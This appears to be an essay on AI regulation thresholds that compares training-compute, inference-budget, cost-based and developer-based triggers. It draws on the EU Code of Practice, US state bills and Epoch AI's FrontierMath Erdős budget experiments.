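Ord suggests that a law could address inference without counting it. The law could cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their developers have post-trained them for heavy use of inference.

The lower threshold would cover some important models that are below the present European and Californian thresholds. One is gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Another is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that Caparelli Piochi puts at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and describes as matching the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The lower threshold would still not cover gpt-oss-20b, at 5.49 × 10^23 FLOP.

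A US Treasury rule already uses a two-tier threshold. It prohibits certain investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if trained mainly on biological sequence data (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, *Beyond FLOPs*). An inspector can check what data a developer used, but post-training "to enable high-inference deployment", in Ord's words, is harder to define.

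The amount of post-training is a poor test. OpenAI's o1 apparently gained a lot from relatively little reasoning training, whereas xAI's Grok 4, as Ord reports, used about 10^26 FLOP for post-training without improving much. If the law covered any model that can write a long reasoning chain, it would cover nearly every new model from a leading company, and 10^24 FLOP would become the general threshold. A user can also draw 5,000 samples from a model without reasoning training. Ord warns that two tiers would add complexity and blur the clear lines that make the present rules effective.

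### Tests with a stated budget

Regulators can learn what a model can do with more inference by having someone test it that way. Ord favours relying more on such tests, provided evaluators assume large inference budgets.

Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories agree to consider the computing resources available at inference time when they assess risk. Their evaluations must also minimise the risk of under-elicitation, or failing to bring out what the model can do. The chapter lists adapting the compute used at test time as one way to do this.

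Evaluators must at least match what relevant attackers could get out of the model, and match the tools and software that providers expect people to use with it. They must receive enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. The chapter also mentions inference compute as a possible trigger for lighter tests during a model's life, so a provider could retest a model whenever it raises the maximum reasoning budget.

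The chapter doesn't specify a number of tokens, attempts or FLOP. Before release, signatories must report to the AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities and what resources the evaluators had. The Office can therefore question a small budget, but two providers whose budgets differ by a factor of a thousand could both claim to follow the code.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with these requirements. Its examples of adapted test-time compute include flexible token limits in cyber tests and "pass@5" results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under pass@5, a task counts as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

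Five attempts are far too few for the break-in case. At a success rate of one in a thousand, five attempts would produce a working program only 0.5% of the time. Even an evaluator who made 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing none succeed and might conclude that the model couldn't do it. It takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. That many attempts are practical when a program checks the results, but hardly practical when a biologist has to read every answer.

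Another rule also has to select a model before the code's safety chapter applies. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Neither gpt-oss model reaches the training-compute threshold at which the AI Act presumes such risk.

A law could drop the training threshold and apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities in a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities or disclose them. Such a law would also be hard to apply during training, when a model's abilities are still changing. The first objection is weaker if the law requires the test for a group of models selected in some other way, because their developers then can't avoid regulation by not testing.

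### Budgets in the FrontierMath Erdős runs

A set of mathematical tests from September 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs automatically. Each attempt ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time.

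A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent software. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

The recorded costs show which problems had at least one solution within a given budget:

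| Budget per attempt | Problems with a recorded solution |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $500 | 4 |
| $700 | 5 |

With the same weights, Astra would have scored at most 1.5% if an evaluator allowed $100, but could have scored 7% with $700 and several attempts. The number of attempts mattered too. Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt at each would probably have failed.

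The agent software and the number of attempts varied between problems, so the table isn't a proper scaling curve. A model may also pace its work differently when it is shown a smaller budget. More money didn't always help either, as Astra solved none of 56 other problems in 172 attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, calculate that at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Across all the attempts, the average was at least $44,000 per problem solved. The $300 attempts were the better value when it doesn't matter which important open problem is solved, but larger budgets could determine whether a particular problem is solved. A person seeking help with one dangerous step also needs a particular problem solved.

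By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The progress can't be credited to larger budgets alone, but it shows how quickly one model's result at one budget can become a poor guide to what is possible.

Extra inference is unusually helpful on these problems because Lean's checker reliably rejects wrong proofs with little compute. It would probably help less on dangerous tasks that have no such checker. However, writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding the argument, so the scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability.

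### The reforms proposed by Caparelli Piochi

The declared maximum per call is one of three reforms that Caparelli Piochi presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. He argues that regulators could add all of them to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes, without waiting for a research breakthrough:

1. Providers would back the declared maximum with signed technical specifications and logs, so that auditors could check it.
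2. Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at several budgets, up to that maximum.
3. Providers would log the full reasoning in high-risk applications and let auditors read it on request. They would also disclose any reasoning that doesn't appear as text and any training that makes the written reasoning a less faithful record of the computation.

Testing at several budgets seems the most useful of these. A single score doesn't show whether the model's performance has leveled off or would improve with a larger budget. If the score rises steadily up to the declared maximum, an evaluator has reason to worry about customers who combine several calls.

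The declaration covers only one call, which is odd given his concern about agents. He points out that one agentic task can involve hundreds of calls, each with extended reasoning, and that tests of single calls miss what agents can do. For gpt-oss-20b, the declared maximum would be the same whether a user asked once or 5,000 times. Providers should also declare how many parallel chains their products run, and evaluators should test repeated attempts even if the product doesn't offer them.

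Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the reforms don't cover small models that inherit abilities from a stronger teacher model. Logs also help explain a model only if its written reasoning reflects what it actually computed, and whether it does is still an open research question. Logs are still useful for counting tokens even if the reasoning is misleading.

### Cost triggers

Some lawmakers have used the cost of training compute as a second criterion. As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. It also covered models distilled from them. Amendments in March 2026 brought its definitions closer to California's. A bill in Arizona, HB 4098, has the same criteria as the original New York text.

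Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that California's SB 1047 gained a similar $100 million condition because critics expected falling compute prices to bring more and more models above 10^26 FLOP. But if a model has to meet both conditions to be covered, falling prices eventually exempt models that exceed the compute threshold. Jack Clark estimated the cost of 10^26 FLOP at $70–100 million, so a model could exceed the compute threshold and still not meet the cost condition.

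A limit on inference spending would cover any model or tool that charges for its use. But it would not catch the break-in attempts, which use 5 million input tokens and 25 million output tokens and would cost about $20 at Inception's prices for Mercury 2.5. If the user owns the computer, there may be no bill.

Epoch AI's experiment also shows that a cost limit can fail when it relies on assumed prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending with the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. The researchers corrected the costs afterwards and removed one solution that had cost $405. But the software had shown Astra a remaining budget of $140 when it had already spent $300, and the model planned its work accordingly.

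The reported cost of roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run equals 68 budgets of $300. At the corrected prices, just the 65 attempts that reached the limit cost more than $35,000, so the smaller figure probably leaves out the accidental overspending. The researchers were careful, had full token records and had no reason to mislead anyone. A company near a legal limit could also choose whether to use the price it charges customers, the rent for the chips or its own internal cost.

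### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law select companies instead of models. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the amount is illustrative. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

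This approach is appealing because the choice among the five totals for best-of-16 would not affect who has to comply. A company above the spending threshold would have duties for its small models, its reasoning services and its groups of agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Under their approach, the regulator could examine the whole system without first answering that question.

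Some risks aren't tied to a single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Ord notes that the EU threshold requires oversight only when a provider places a model on the market, which he sees as a reason to consider regulating companies. A law that regulates companies could require them to report regularly on new capabilities, whether or not they attribute those capabilities to a new model.

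Thresholds based on spending have accounting problems too. The sample definition covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of creating models with broad, roughly human-level reasoning abilities, and companies could disagree about which projects qualify. They might classify the compute used to generate training data as customer service, or divide the budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. This is fairly convincing for the largest developers, whose budgets are far above any likely threshold, but less so for developers near it.

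The more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. A small company that builds a powerful loop around someone else's models could spend far less than $1 billion, and so could a person who runs 5,000 copies of one question. At most, the law could require the developer of an open model to run large-budget tests before publishing the weights.

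They also discuss a mixed design in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. This would keep a familiar trigger while also covering company activities unrelated to that model. California's SB 53 already combines two kinds of trigger, a compute threshold and a revenue test.

### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is still well suited to use as a first filter, which only has to narrow the field to a manageable group of models for closer examination. Developers know the total roughly in advance, and auditors can check it later. It is also comparable across companies, according to Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind writers. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track the resources going into large training runs, prepare for the likely advances and keep the burden on the big companies that can best bear it.

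No inference limit offers all of this. The training total of gpt-oss-120b is the same in every row of the best-of-16 table, and it doesn't change when a customer writes a new loop. People disagree about what belongs in a training total. Including the teacher's training raised the total for gpt-oss-20b about tenfold in an earlier example, which is small compared with a factor of 16,000.

Training compute is also hard to manipulate without a loss. A developer that trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model, whereas it loses little by dividing one request into ten. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers will stop just short of the threshold and release worse models, but those developers would at least have to give up performance. Both authors also accept the need for a clear line, since a qualitative test with many parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied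 to them.

Inference scaling doesn't remove the advantage of large training runs, which held at every level of token use in Ruiloba Portilla's data. If the most capable systems still come from the largest training runs, the filter will keep flagging them, and evaluators can then measure what extra inference adds.

This argument is stronger for finding the most capable models than for finding every dangerous one. A model can be well behind the leaders and still exceed a fixed level of danger, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about proliferation implies. Caputo sees growing evidence that the period of progress driven by pre-training is ending. Developers can also use distillation to move abilities into smaller models, which total training compute may not reflect.

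In Europe, the threshold doesn't have to be right for every model, because providers can rebut the presumption for models above it and the Commission can designate models below it. Tests with large inference budgets could provide evidence in both cases. California's SB 53 includes no power to designate models, but the state's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still reflects technological developments.
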